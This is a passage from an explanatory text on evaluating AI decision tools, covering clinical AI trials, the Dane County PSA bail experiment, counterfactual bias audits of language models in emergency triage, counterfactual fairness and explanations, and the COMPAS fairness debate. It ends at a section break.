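Yao and colleagues tested a neural network that reads electrocardiograms for signs of a low ejection fraction, meaning the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. Their trial covered 22,641 adults at 45 primary care sites. Doctors who received the network's results newly diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% under usual care. The difference is about one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.01 to 1.61, so the true effect could be very small.

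Among patients whom the network classed as likely to have the condition, doctors diagnosed it in 19.5% of the AI group and 14.5% of the usual-care group. Doctors in the usual-care group did not see the network's result but still made the diagnosis about three-quarters as often. An evaluation of the network alone would have credited it with all the cases, including those doctors would have found without it.

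Boustani and colleagues tested a model that searched patients' electronic records for signs of dementia and alerted primary care clinicians. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, report that clinicians with the model newly diagnosed dementia in 10.3% of patients, against 12.4% in the comparison group. That difference could easily be chance. Clinicians with the model didn't order more diagnostic assessments either (27.8% against 29%), so the alerts don't seem to have prompted them to investigate.

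In a third group, clinicians had both the marker and a questionnaire that patients filled in, and new diagnoses rose to 15.4%. Perhaps clinicians acted on the marker only when the patient's own answers pointed the same way. But no group had the questionnaire alone, so the questionnaire may have caused the whole increase.

Jain and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about why the ECG tool succeeded where the marker failed, because the studies differ in too many ways. One possible reason is that a doctor can check an ECG result with an ultrasound scan, while a dementia assessment takes longer and the patient may not want one. Jain and colleagues also point out that a new diagnosis does not in itself benefit the patient. Of the ten AI studies in their review, only two were trials that measured outcomes important to patients, and neither showed that the AI had improved them.

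Results from hospitals are slightly better. Taj and colleagues found that AI systems consistently improved the process of care, for example by getting antibiotics to patients sooner. Four of their nine studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those four weren't randomized. Taj and colleagues suspect that the benefit depends as much on who receives an alert and how that person responds as on the model's accuracy.

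### The Public Safety Assessment in Dane County

Researchers have run far fewer trials of this kind in courts. The first randomized trial of a risk score in real bail hearings took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, and tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses a defendant's age and eight or so facts about his criminal history to score, from 1 to 6, his risk of missing court and his risk of being arrested again. It also flags a high risk of violence. A second formula combines the scores with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no payment. Unlike Northpointe, the PSA's developers publish how they calculate the scores, so secrecy can't explain the trial's results.

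In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk gave each case the next number in a sequence. The judge (strictly, a court commissioner) received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them if the number was even, and decided without it if the number was odd. In both groups the judge had a police affidavit about the arrest and could hear from the lawyers. Randomization ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the first published analyses cover 1,891 people, about 40% of the cases enrolled.

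The researchers could calculate the recommendation for every case, including those in which the judge never saw it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* compares it with what the judge decided:

| Judge's decision | PSA recommendation | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
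| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| All cases | | 943 | 948 |

The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of cases without the printout and in 76% with it. The PSA influenced some decisions, but not many. The changes went both ways and nearly canceled out, so about a quarter of defendants had to post cash bail with or without the printout.

### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

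To find out whether the decisions got better, the researchers had to count two kinds of mistake. A judge can grant a signature bond to someone whom the police then rearrest, or demand cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. The second kind is invisible in any single case, because of the selective labels problem. But randomization makes it possible to work out how much the *number* of such mistakes changed. An earlier version of the trial data shows how:

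| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, rearrested | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, not rearrested | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail, behavior on a signature bond unknown | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Some share of all defendants would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows how large it is, but because chance formed the two groups, it should be the same in both, apart from luck. In each group, this share consists of the people who got a signature bond and weren't rearrested, plus the people who got cash bail unnecessarily. If the first part is larger with the PSA, the second must be smaller by the same amount:

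unnecessary bail with the PSA − unnecessary bail without it = 52.4% − 53.1% = −0.7 points

Visible mistakes fell by 1.1 points, so the total fell by a little under two points, which could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about nine points fewer mistakes to about six points more, so the interim data can't rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm. The fuller analysis in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* also finds no significant improvement.

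The method assumes that the PSA affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if, for example, a defendant behaved more carefully because he had heard that his score was high. The method also assumes that scores seen in earlier cases don't influence the judge in later ones. A judge who learned from the printouts to worry about certain kinds of record might have worried about them in the odd-numbered cases too, and the trial would then understate the PSA's effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) examines a related problem by simulating additional judges and dividing the Dane County cases among them to see how the assignment of cases changes the estimated effect.

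### What the score would have done alone

The PSA decided none of the hearings in the trial, but the researchers could still set limits on how well it would have done. When the judge and the PSA agreed, they were right or wrong together, so those cases don't affect the comparison. When the judge granted a signature bond and the PSA recommended cash bail, the court records show whether the police rearrested the defendant. In the 89 and 70 cases in which the judge demanded cash bail and the PSA recommended a signature bond, the records don't show what would have happened under a signature bond. The researchers allowed for every possibility in those cases, from no rearrests to a rearrest in every case, and so got a range instead of a single figure.

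The range was narrow enough to show that relying on the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge's decisions did. It showed no clear difference in the number of defendants rearrested after a signature bond. Which is better therefore depends on how bad each mistake is. The judge is clearly better if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. At lower ratios, the data don't show which is better, and the PSA was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried. They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a now outdated language model, and it too was harsher than the judge.

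These results look much worse for algorithms than those of Kleinberg and colleagues in New York, but the two studies are hard to compare. Dane County used a short formula designed for the whole country rather than a complex model fitted to local records, and its judges could ignore the formula, unlike the simulated judges in New York.

### Why nothing changed

In the final report on the complete trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) confirm that the PSA moved decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, for example, 45% got a signature bond when the judge had the PSA, compared with 58% when the judge didn't. But the share of defendants with a new arrest or citation didn't differ significantly between the PSA group (28%) and the other group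 (27%), and neither did missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call guesses. The first is that the PSA didn't predict well in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only somewhat more often than people with low ones. Ordinary validation on local records could have revealed this. The second is that bail made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. The other 95% would behave the same either way, so even a perfect prediction would have done little to help the judge.

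If the second explanation is right, it also casts doubt on how the researchers counted mistakes. They treated cash bail as the correct decision for anyone who would be rearrested on a signature bond, but cash bail achieves nothing if that person would be rearrested under it too. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts defendants into four groups. Some would not be rearrested whatever the judge decides, some would be rearrested only without cash bail, some only with it, and some in either case. A risk score gives high scores to both the second and fourth groups, though cash bail prevents rearrests only in the second.

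*Triage Score* uses data from a later trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. The judges there were harsher than the recommendations. In 52.7% of the cases without the PSA, the judge demanded cash bail where the PSA recommended release, and this fell to 46.1% in the cases with it. In Dane County, the recommendations were harsher than the judge. The scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own judges and its own formula for turning scores into recommendations, so a trial in one court is a poor guide to what the tool will do in another.

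Dane County wanted a local test because, as the chair of its justice council said, without one "the results may be unforeseen and unexpected" (Dane County Community Justice Council, *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study*, 2024). But Clark-Bernhardt's memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (2019) announced that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody starting in January 2020, four years before the final report.

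### Joint performance as one sign of reliability

Researchers call it *complementarity* when a person with a tool does better than either would alone. This is uncommon. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI often did better than people alone, but on prediction tasks they did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The design of the experiments may partly explain this. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that people are better at combining their own judgment with a tool's advice if they learn the right answer after each case. Radiologists often get such feedback, but judges who demand cash bail don't.

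Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that complementarity, where a person and a tool together do better than either alone, shouldn't be the standard for relying on assisted decisions. It isn't necessary, because a doctor who follows a tool that is always right is perfectly reliable without improving on it. It isn't sufficient either. If a doctor misjudges 60 scans in 100, the tool misjudges 55 and the two together misjudge 50, they have achieved complementarity but are still wrong half the time. The pair can also do well on average but badly for a particular group of patients, and complementarity doesn't measure how much time and effort the improvement took.

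They propose to treat complementarity as one of the reliability indicators in Durán's computational reliabilism. It counts for more when the gain is large, lasts through software updates and doesn't exhaust the staff. Other indicators include a suitable label, validation under the intended conditions of use, and training for users. On this account, the person and the tool have to be reliable when working together under a fixed procedure. This partly answers Schmidt and Blatt's complaint that Durán had not worked out what follows from including the user. It also changes whose belief is at issue, since a patient or a defendant may need grounds for accepting a decision that someone else made with the tool.

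The trials support the main claim of Ferrario and colleagues. MASAI can't show complementarity, because no group relied on the software alone. Its clearest benefit was fewer hours of reading, which a count of errors would leave out. In Dane County, a judge and a score would have met the standard of complementarity if together they predicted rearrest better than either did alone. But if only one defendant in twenty responds to bail, they would still have prevented very few arrests.

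## Counterfactual tests: changing an input to see whether the output changes

The Dane County trial showed how judges responded to a score, but a trial can't show which facts about a defendant affected the score. Someone who can run the tool on cases she chooses can find out part of this without seeing inside it, by changing a fact in a case, running the tool again and comparing the outputs. For example, a hospital that could submit edited charts to version 1 of Epic's sepsis model could have scored each chart with and without the antibiotics and learned how much of the score came from the doctor's own suspicion.

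People use counterfactual tests to answer different questions, and a tool can do well on one and badly on another. An auditor may run a *paired test*, changing one detail in thousands of cases and counting how often the output changes. A defendant may want to know the smallest change that would have given him a better score. A critic may ask what score the defendant would have received if he had belonged to another group, including all the ways his life would have been different as a result.

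### Changing one detail

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine large language models (programs that generate text in response to a prompt) 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical details but a different patient background. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and were more likely to recommend no further testing for low-income patients. The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+.

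The most quoted result is that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times too often, but accounts differ on the baseline. The review compares these patients with other groups, while Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) compares the recommendations with what was clinically indicated. If the models recommended too many assessments for everyone, the second comparison would make that general excess look like an effect of the patient's label. Isolating the label's effect requires comparing each case with the same case without the label.

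Even that comparison can mislead, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, took 9,346 emergency cases from a Boston hospital, invented a first name for each patient, and made a copy of each case with the opposite gender and a name to match. Five models rated the urgency of every case from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The ratio in the table is the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent rating, divided by the number in which the man did.

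| Model | Rating changed with gender and name | Ratio, women to men | Rating changed after removing name, age and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews decided in advance to attribute any rate below 5% to chance, and all five models exceeded it. They measured the noise directly only for Gemini, which changed two of 499 ratings when they ran the same cases twice. The twins differed only in name and gender, so removing those details should make the two texts identical, and any changes in the last column should be noise, although Young and Matthews read that column as showing how well it works to hide the patient's identity from the model. If those changes are noise, DeepSeek changes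 its ratings about as often when the texts are identical as when the patient's gender differs.

The direction of the changes in DeepSeek's ratings is strong evidence of a gender effect, although we can infer almost nothing about it from the overall rate of 12%. Noise should lower the woman's urgency about as often as the man's, but DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in about 8.2% of pairs and the man less urgent in 3.8%. Among patients with chest pain, the counts were 91 and 10. Nemotron's main problem is inconsistency. Its ratings change so often that a nurse who ran it twice on the same patient could easily get two different answers.

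A calibration check would not have revealed DeepSeek's bias. Among patients with the same DeepSeek rating, the proportions of women and men who later needed hospital care never differed by more than 1.3 percentage points.

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) first ran ten models five times each on 352 children's emergency cases to check for noise. They dropped one model that gave the same answer all five times in under 4% of cases. They then added a single phrase to each case, such as "uninsured", and told the models to ignore such details. A model they had trained for this task changed its rating 5% of the time, while MedGemma-27B-IT, a larger model designed for medicine, did so 41% of the time.

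The direction of the changes mattered here too. The untrained version of the researchers' own model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its rating in 19% of cases when told that the child had stable housing and in 18% when told that the child was homeless. Stable housing nearly always made the rating less urgent, and homelessness usually made it more urgent, so two children with the same symptoms could get different ratings because of an irrelevant fact, whether they had a home.

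A tool could also get a perfect result by ignoring everything the auditor adds. Aljohani and colleagues therefore included facts that should matter. When they added that the child was having a seizure on arrival, their trained model raised the urgency in every case. They also point out that some background facts are medically relevant. A call ahead from an ambulance crew may mean that the child is very ill, so an auditor has to decide which facts should make no difference before she can call a change an error.

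### Odd patients and unstated facts

Changing one fact while holding the rest fixed can create a person who doesn't exist. Young and Matthews left out 22 cases, including pregnancies and prostate complaints, for which a gender swap would make no medical sense. Less extreme combinations can also cause trouble. When they changed the gender but kept the name, producing patients such as a 59-year-old man called Keisha, Gemini no longer rated women as less urgent more often than men. Its bias appeared only when the name and gender changed together. (They ran this version through a different online service, which may account for part of the difference.)

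The result also depends on how the auditor reveals the fact. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted the matched guise method from sociolinguistics, in which people hear recordings in different dialects and judge the speakers' characters. They showed language models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, and asked what the writers were like. According to Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*, the models included GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are all long out of date.

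Language models produced words like "brilliant" and "intelligent" when asked directly about Black people, but "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant" when shown Black dialect without any mention of race. They also proposed harsher punishments for hypothetical defendants who used the dialect, as Gupta reports in *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect*. An auditor who only swapped the words "Black" and "white" would have missed this, and might have concluded that the models favored Black defendants.

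*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that the contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been trained with human feedback. That training may have taught the models to speak well of a group when someone names it, but left their associations with its dialect unchanged. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the people who wrote tweets with the same meaning, first separately and then together. The bias was stronger when the models saw both tweets together. Testing each case separately could therefore understate the bias of a tool that compares people directly.

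### Changing what group membership causes

Dialect is one of many things that a person's group can influence. Where he lives and how often the police stop him are others, and a tool can respond to all of them without ever receiving his race as an input. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, therefore ask what the output would have been if a person had belonged to another group and everything caused by his group had changed as well. A predictor is *counterfactually fair* if, for every person, every output *y* and every other group *a′*,

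P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here *A* is the person's group, *X* is the other recorded facts about him, and Ŷ is the predictor's output. *U* is the background facts that his group doesn't cause. The arrow means that we set the group to a given value and work out the consequences. Both sides of the equation concern the same person, with his actual group and record, so the definition doesn't compare him with somebody else who has a similar record.

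To calculate the counterfactual output, we infer the background facts from the person's record, change his group, and then recalculate everything that depends on the group, including the output.

Suppose a risk score ignores group and adds two points for each prior arrest. Members of group A live in a lightly policed district and members of group B in a heavily policed one. The same conduct leads to one arrest in the first district and two in the second. A man from group B has two arrests, so his score is 4. If an auditor runs a paired test that changes his group label but not his arrests, the score is still 4, and the auditor finds no problem.

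For the causal counterfactual, we first infer that his conduct leads to two arrests under heavy policing. We then place him in group A, and therefore in the other district, where the same conduct leads to one arrest. His score falls to 2, so the tool isn't counterfactually fair.

The tests can also conflict in the opposite direction. Suppose the designers correct for differences in policing by adding two points per arrest for members of group A and one point per arrest for members of group B.

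| | Actual score | Only the label changed | Group and arrests changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two points for every arrest | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Points adjusted for group | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The adjusted score fails the paired test but is counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers like red cars, and so do members of a certain race, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges by color alone will overcharge members of that race, while a formula that also includes race can correct for this. Deleting race from the inputs can therefore make a fair formula unfair. A court might still object to a score that openly counts one group's arrests differently from another's.

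### Whose causal story?

The two-point difference in the example depends on what we assumed about policing. If police were equally active in both districts, and the man had two arrests because he had offended twice as often for reasons unrelated to his group, he would also have had two arrests in group A, and the original score would pass the test. Arrest records can't show which account is true, for the same reason they can't show how many people reoffend.

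Better data might not settle which causal model is right, either. Kusner and colleagues say that counterfactual assumptions are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of causal equations fit the same observations. They recommend treating the untestable parts of a causal model as provisional conjectures, but a defendant and a prosecutor are likely to offer different ones.

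The definition also requires a score to ignore some real differences between groups. Suppose discrimination by employers leaves members of group B poorer, and poverty leads some of them to steal. Their higher rate of theft is real, but it results from their group membership, so a counterfactually fair score can't count it against them. Kusner and colleagues accept this kind of conclusion in their example of loans, where prejudice in hiring makes some people more likely to default. But someone worried about future victims of theft may want the judge to know the actual risk.

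The problem is more obvious in medicine, because sex affects the risk of many diseases, and a triage tool that disregarded everything sex causes would serve both women and men badly. Kusner and colleagues let the user choose which attributes to protect, so a hospital could leave sex off the list. But then the definition would not protect women with chest pain from a model like DeepSeek. Some versions of the definition forbid only certain causal pathways from the attribute to the output, which helps if people can agree which pathways are unfair.

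Kusner and colleagues tried their approach on data from 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam, race and sex. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.873 with all the inputs, and 0.918 and 0.929 for the two counterfactually fair models. The loss of accuracy is small, and the true loss may be even smaller. The researchers believed the first-year grades were themselves biased, so a model that removes bias should match them somewhat less closely.

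### The nearest case with a different result

Statistics about thousands of other people may be of no use to a defendant who wants to contest his score. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling him how the facts about him would have had to differ for the tool to give another result. A rejected borrower, for instance, might learn that he would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. He can use this to check the facts, challenge the decision or decide what to change, without needing to understand the model.

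To find such an explanation, a computer looks for the case closest to the person's own that gets the desired output:

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here *x* is the actual case, *x′* is the altered one, *f* is the model and *y′* is the desired output. The first term penalizes altered cases that miss the desired output, and the second penalizes those far from the actual case. In practice the computer keeps raising λ, which gives the first term more weight, until it finds a case whose output is close enough to the desired one.

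Distance needs a common scale, since one arrest and one year of age are not obviously the same size of change. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each fact by its *median absolute deviation*, the typical distance between people's values and the middle value, and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

This measure tends to favor explanations that change only a few facts, which are easier to understand.

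Suppose a score adds two points per prior arrest and four points for being under 25, and the tool recommends cash bail for any score above 6. A man of 22 with three arrests scores 10. The median absolute deviation is two arrests for criminal record and eight years for age. He could reach 6 in two simple ways:

| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two fewer arrests | 6 | 2 / 2 = 1 |
| Three years older | 6 | 3 / 8 = 0.375 |

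The nearest counterfactual is that the tool would not have recommended cash bail if he had been 25. This is true, but he can't change his age. If two of the arrests on his record belong to another man with the same name, he needs the counterfactual about arrests instead. Which counterfactual is nearest also depends on the population used for comparison. If the typical deviation were six arrests instead of two, the distance for arrests would be about 0.33 and that counterfactual would come first, even though neither he nor the tool had changed. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which seems sensible, but someone still has to choose which ones to give.

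The search can also return impossible values. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law school grades, with race coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. Their first attempts changed one student's race to 0.3 and another's to −0.4. When they allowed only 0 and 1, the search returned a college grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. Rescaling the distances eliminated the impossible grades. The explanation for black students was then that they would have had an average predicted score if they had been white and their exam result had been somewhat different.

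None of the explanations for white students mentioned race, although the same network produced them. If an explanation changes someone's race, race affected that person's result, but an explanation that doesn't change race is no evidence that race was irrelevant. A vendor could therefore give every defendant a true explanation and never reveal that the tool uses race. Wachter and colleagues think that large statistical studies are better at finding systematic bias.

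They also built a network that estimates diabetes risk from eight facts about a patient. For one woman, they calculated that with an insulin level of 154.3 her risk score would have been 0.51. This describes only what the network would have done with a different number, though it sounds like medical advice. The method treats her insulin, weight and age as if each could change alone, and it doesn't show that changing her insulin would make her less likely to develop diabetes.

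### Access to the tool

Someone with access to COMPAS could have told Loomis how much his score would change if one of his twelve recorded arrests was a mistake. They could have produced this counterfactual explanation by running COMPAS again with eleven arrests, without disclosing the formula.

Vendors have a reason to limit such requests, because enough of them can reveal how a simple tool works. In the bail example, comparing the scores for two and three arrests shows that each arrest adds two points. An independent examiner could run the tests confidentially, but she would have to be free to choose the cases, since a vendor could avoid those its tool handles badly. These tests are unnecessary for the Public Safety Assessment, because a defense lawyer can work out the effect of a disputed conviction from the published scoring.

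### Consistent and wrong

A paired test doesn't measure accuracy, even when the tester has full access to the system. A sepsis alarm that never sounds would pass because it treats both patients in every pair alike. Something similar happened when Young and Matthews told Gemini to reason step by step before rating each patient's urgency. The model no longer rated women as less urgent more often than it did men, but it also put 93% of all patients in the most urgent category.

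A 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer version of the chatbot, found that race and gender had no significant effect on 960 responses about how urgently patients needed care, though that may have been too few responses to detect a small effect. But the model underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). These emergencies included diabetic ketoacidosis, which can be fatal if treatment is delayed.

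## Fairness audits: comparing error rates between groups

A fairness audit compares a tool's outputs with what happened to real people, whereas a paired test compares the outputs with each other. The auditor makes this comparison separately for each group to see whether the tool makes more mistakes, or different mistakes, about some groups than others. She first chooses the groups, the outcome used to judge whether the tool was right, and the score at which a person counts as flagged. She then calculates each group's error rates, estimates how much of any gap could be due to chance, and decides which gaps matter.

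### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica used Florida's open-records law to get the COMPAS scores of people booked into jail in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the reporters did the audit. They took each defendant's race from the sheriff's records and checked whether the defendant was arrested again within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. They chose two years because Northpointe says in its guide that the score predicts a new offense in that period. They counted any score of 5 or more out of 10 as a flag. Northpointe labels those scores medium or high risk and says in its guide that they attract more interest from supervision agencies.

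| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The *false positive rate* (one minus the specificity) is the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool flagged, which was 805 of 1,795 for Black defendants. The *false negative rate* (one minus the sensitivity) is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool didn't flag, which was 532 of 1,901 for Black defendants. Black defendants who had no new arrest were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged, and white defendants who were arrested again were much more likely than Black ones to have been rated low-risk. ProPublica concluded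 that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

The 21-point gap in false positive rates is too large for chance to explain. By the standard formula, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 18 to 25 points. The gap in positive predictive value is only 4 points, with an interval from roughly zero to 8, so chance might account for it. These intervals don't allow for errors in the records. ProPublica matched scores to arrests by name and date of birth, and found wrong matches in nearly 4% of a sample of 400.

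Black defendants in Broward County also had longer criminal records on average, which might account for their higher scores. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova checked this in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), using defendants without a new arrest. Among them, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge. The remaining gap doesn't prove that COMPAS responds to race, because the tool also uses facts missing from her data, such as answers about criminal associates.

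### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe replied that a flag should mean the same thing whoever receives it, and that in Broward County it roughly did, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants had a new arrest. Statisticians call this *predictive parity*. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel reanalyzed ProPublica's data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race. They were checking calibration between groups, which Chouldechova defines as follows:

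P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = b) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = w) for every score s

Here *S* is the score, *Y* = 1 means a new arrest, and *R* is the defendant's group. The score doesn't have to be a probability to meet this condition. A score of 7 can correspond to any rearrest rate, as long as that rate is the same for Black and white defendants. Chouldechova confirmed that COMPAS comes close to meeting the condition and that it meets predictive parity at the cutoff ProPublica used.

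Both sides had their arithmetic right, but they were answering different questions. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who had a new arrest. A judge wants to know this because she has the score but doesn't know what the defendant will do. The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool had flagged. A defendant who intends to stay out of trouble has more reason to care about that rate. ProPublica made this point in its answer to Northpointe, writing that things "look very different" from the perspective of defendants wrongly classified as future criminals.

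### Why the measures conflict

A better tool might seem able to satisfy both sides. Chouldechova showed that it usually can't, because the measures are linked by arithmetic. Suppose a group has *N* people, and a share *p* of them (the base rate) will have a new arrest. The tool correctly flags *Np*(1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. It wrongly flags *N*(1 − *p*) × FPR people, where FPR is the false positive rate. Among flagged people, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Therefore

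N(1 − p) × FPR = [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × Np(1 − FNR)

and dividing both sides by *N*(1 − *p*) gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate, everything on the right is equal except *p*. The group with the higher base rate must then have the higher false positive rate. Here is an invented case with 1,000 people in each group:

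| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will have a new arrest | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 325 | 260 |
| Wrongly flagged | 217 | 173 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 35% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The only exceptions are a tool whose flags are never wrong and a tool that never flags anyone who will have a new arrest. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result at about the same time for the average scores that a calibrated tool gives to each group. Neither result depends on the tool being opaque. The same arithmetic applies to Rudin's three readable rules and to a judge who sorts defendants into risky and safe without any tool.

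In ProPublica's data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, so COMPAS couldn't have had both predictive parity and equal error rates. The gap in false positive rates therefore doesn't show by itself that the tool misjudged anyone, though the gap could still be harmful.

The base rates were too high. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in building the dataset raised the overall rate of rearrest from 36.2% to 45.1%. Among people with less than two years of follow-up, ProPublica had kept only those with a new arrest. ProPublica's main finding still holds, because the mistake hardly affects the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people without a new arrest, or the false negative rate, which is calculated only from people with one. But recalculating the positive predictive value with the corrected base rate and the same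 error rates lowers it from 61% to about 52% for all defendants, which means that nearly half of the flags were wrong.

### The ways out and their costs

A court that wants equal false positive rates could keep predictive parity and let the false negative rates differ. Chouldechova calculated that, to do this in Broward County, COMPAS would have had to miss around 70% of the Black defendants who went on to be arrested, compared with the 28% it actually missed. Many more people would then have been released as low-risk and later arrested, some for crimes with victims.

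The court could instead accept a gap in false positive rates like the one between groups A and B. That gap would harm people in group A who would have stayed out of trouble, because they are more likely to be flagged than similar people in group B.

Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be better to give up predictive parity, for example by setting a different cutoff for each group. If groups A and B both had a false positive rate of 36% and a false negative rate of 35%, a flag would be right 64% of the time in group A and 55% of the time in group B. A judge would have to remember that a flag was less reliable for group B. In Broward County, a white defendant with a score of 6 might be flagged when a Black defendant with the same score was not, although Black and white defendants with that score were about equally likely to be arrested again. The white defendant could reasonably complain that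 the court was treating him more harshly because of his race.

More accurate predictions would reduce the conflict but not remove it. If 90% of flags were right and the tool still missed 35% of rearrests, the false positive rates in groups A and B would be 7% and 5%. COMPAS is much less accurate than this. ProPublica found that it ranked pairs of defendants correctly about 64% of the time.

It also matters what the flag is for. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which flagged defendants get the longest sentence the guidelines allow and everyone else gets the shortest. Among people who won't reoffend, the average extra sentence for Black defendants is then

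(longest − shortest) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for white defendants)

With a range of 12 months and the Broward County figures, this comes to about two and a half months. But if a flag led to a place in a job program, the same error rates would mostly disadvantage white defendants, because the tool missed 48% of the white defendants who were later arrested.

Hospitals face the same choice, and the answer depends on the model. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) argue that an audit of a sepsis alert should give priority to differences between groups in missed cases at a fixed alarm rate, because delay can kill. For a model that predicts death in intensive care, they also worry about false positives, which could lead doctors to discuss limiting treatment with the family of a patient who would have survived. *One Size Fits None* (2025) adds that equal performance for every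 group may not be achievable, and that a model with a known weakness can still help patients who would otherwise have no decision support, if its users are warned about it. That seems right for a tool that offers extra care, but it is much less reassuring to a defendant whom a tool may help send to jail.

All of these options rely on the recorded base rates. If police catch a larger share of offenders in one group, the true rates may be closer together or further apart than the recorded ones. Chouldechova notes that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015, so some people counted as false positives probably did reoffend.

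### The health-cost algorithm

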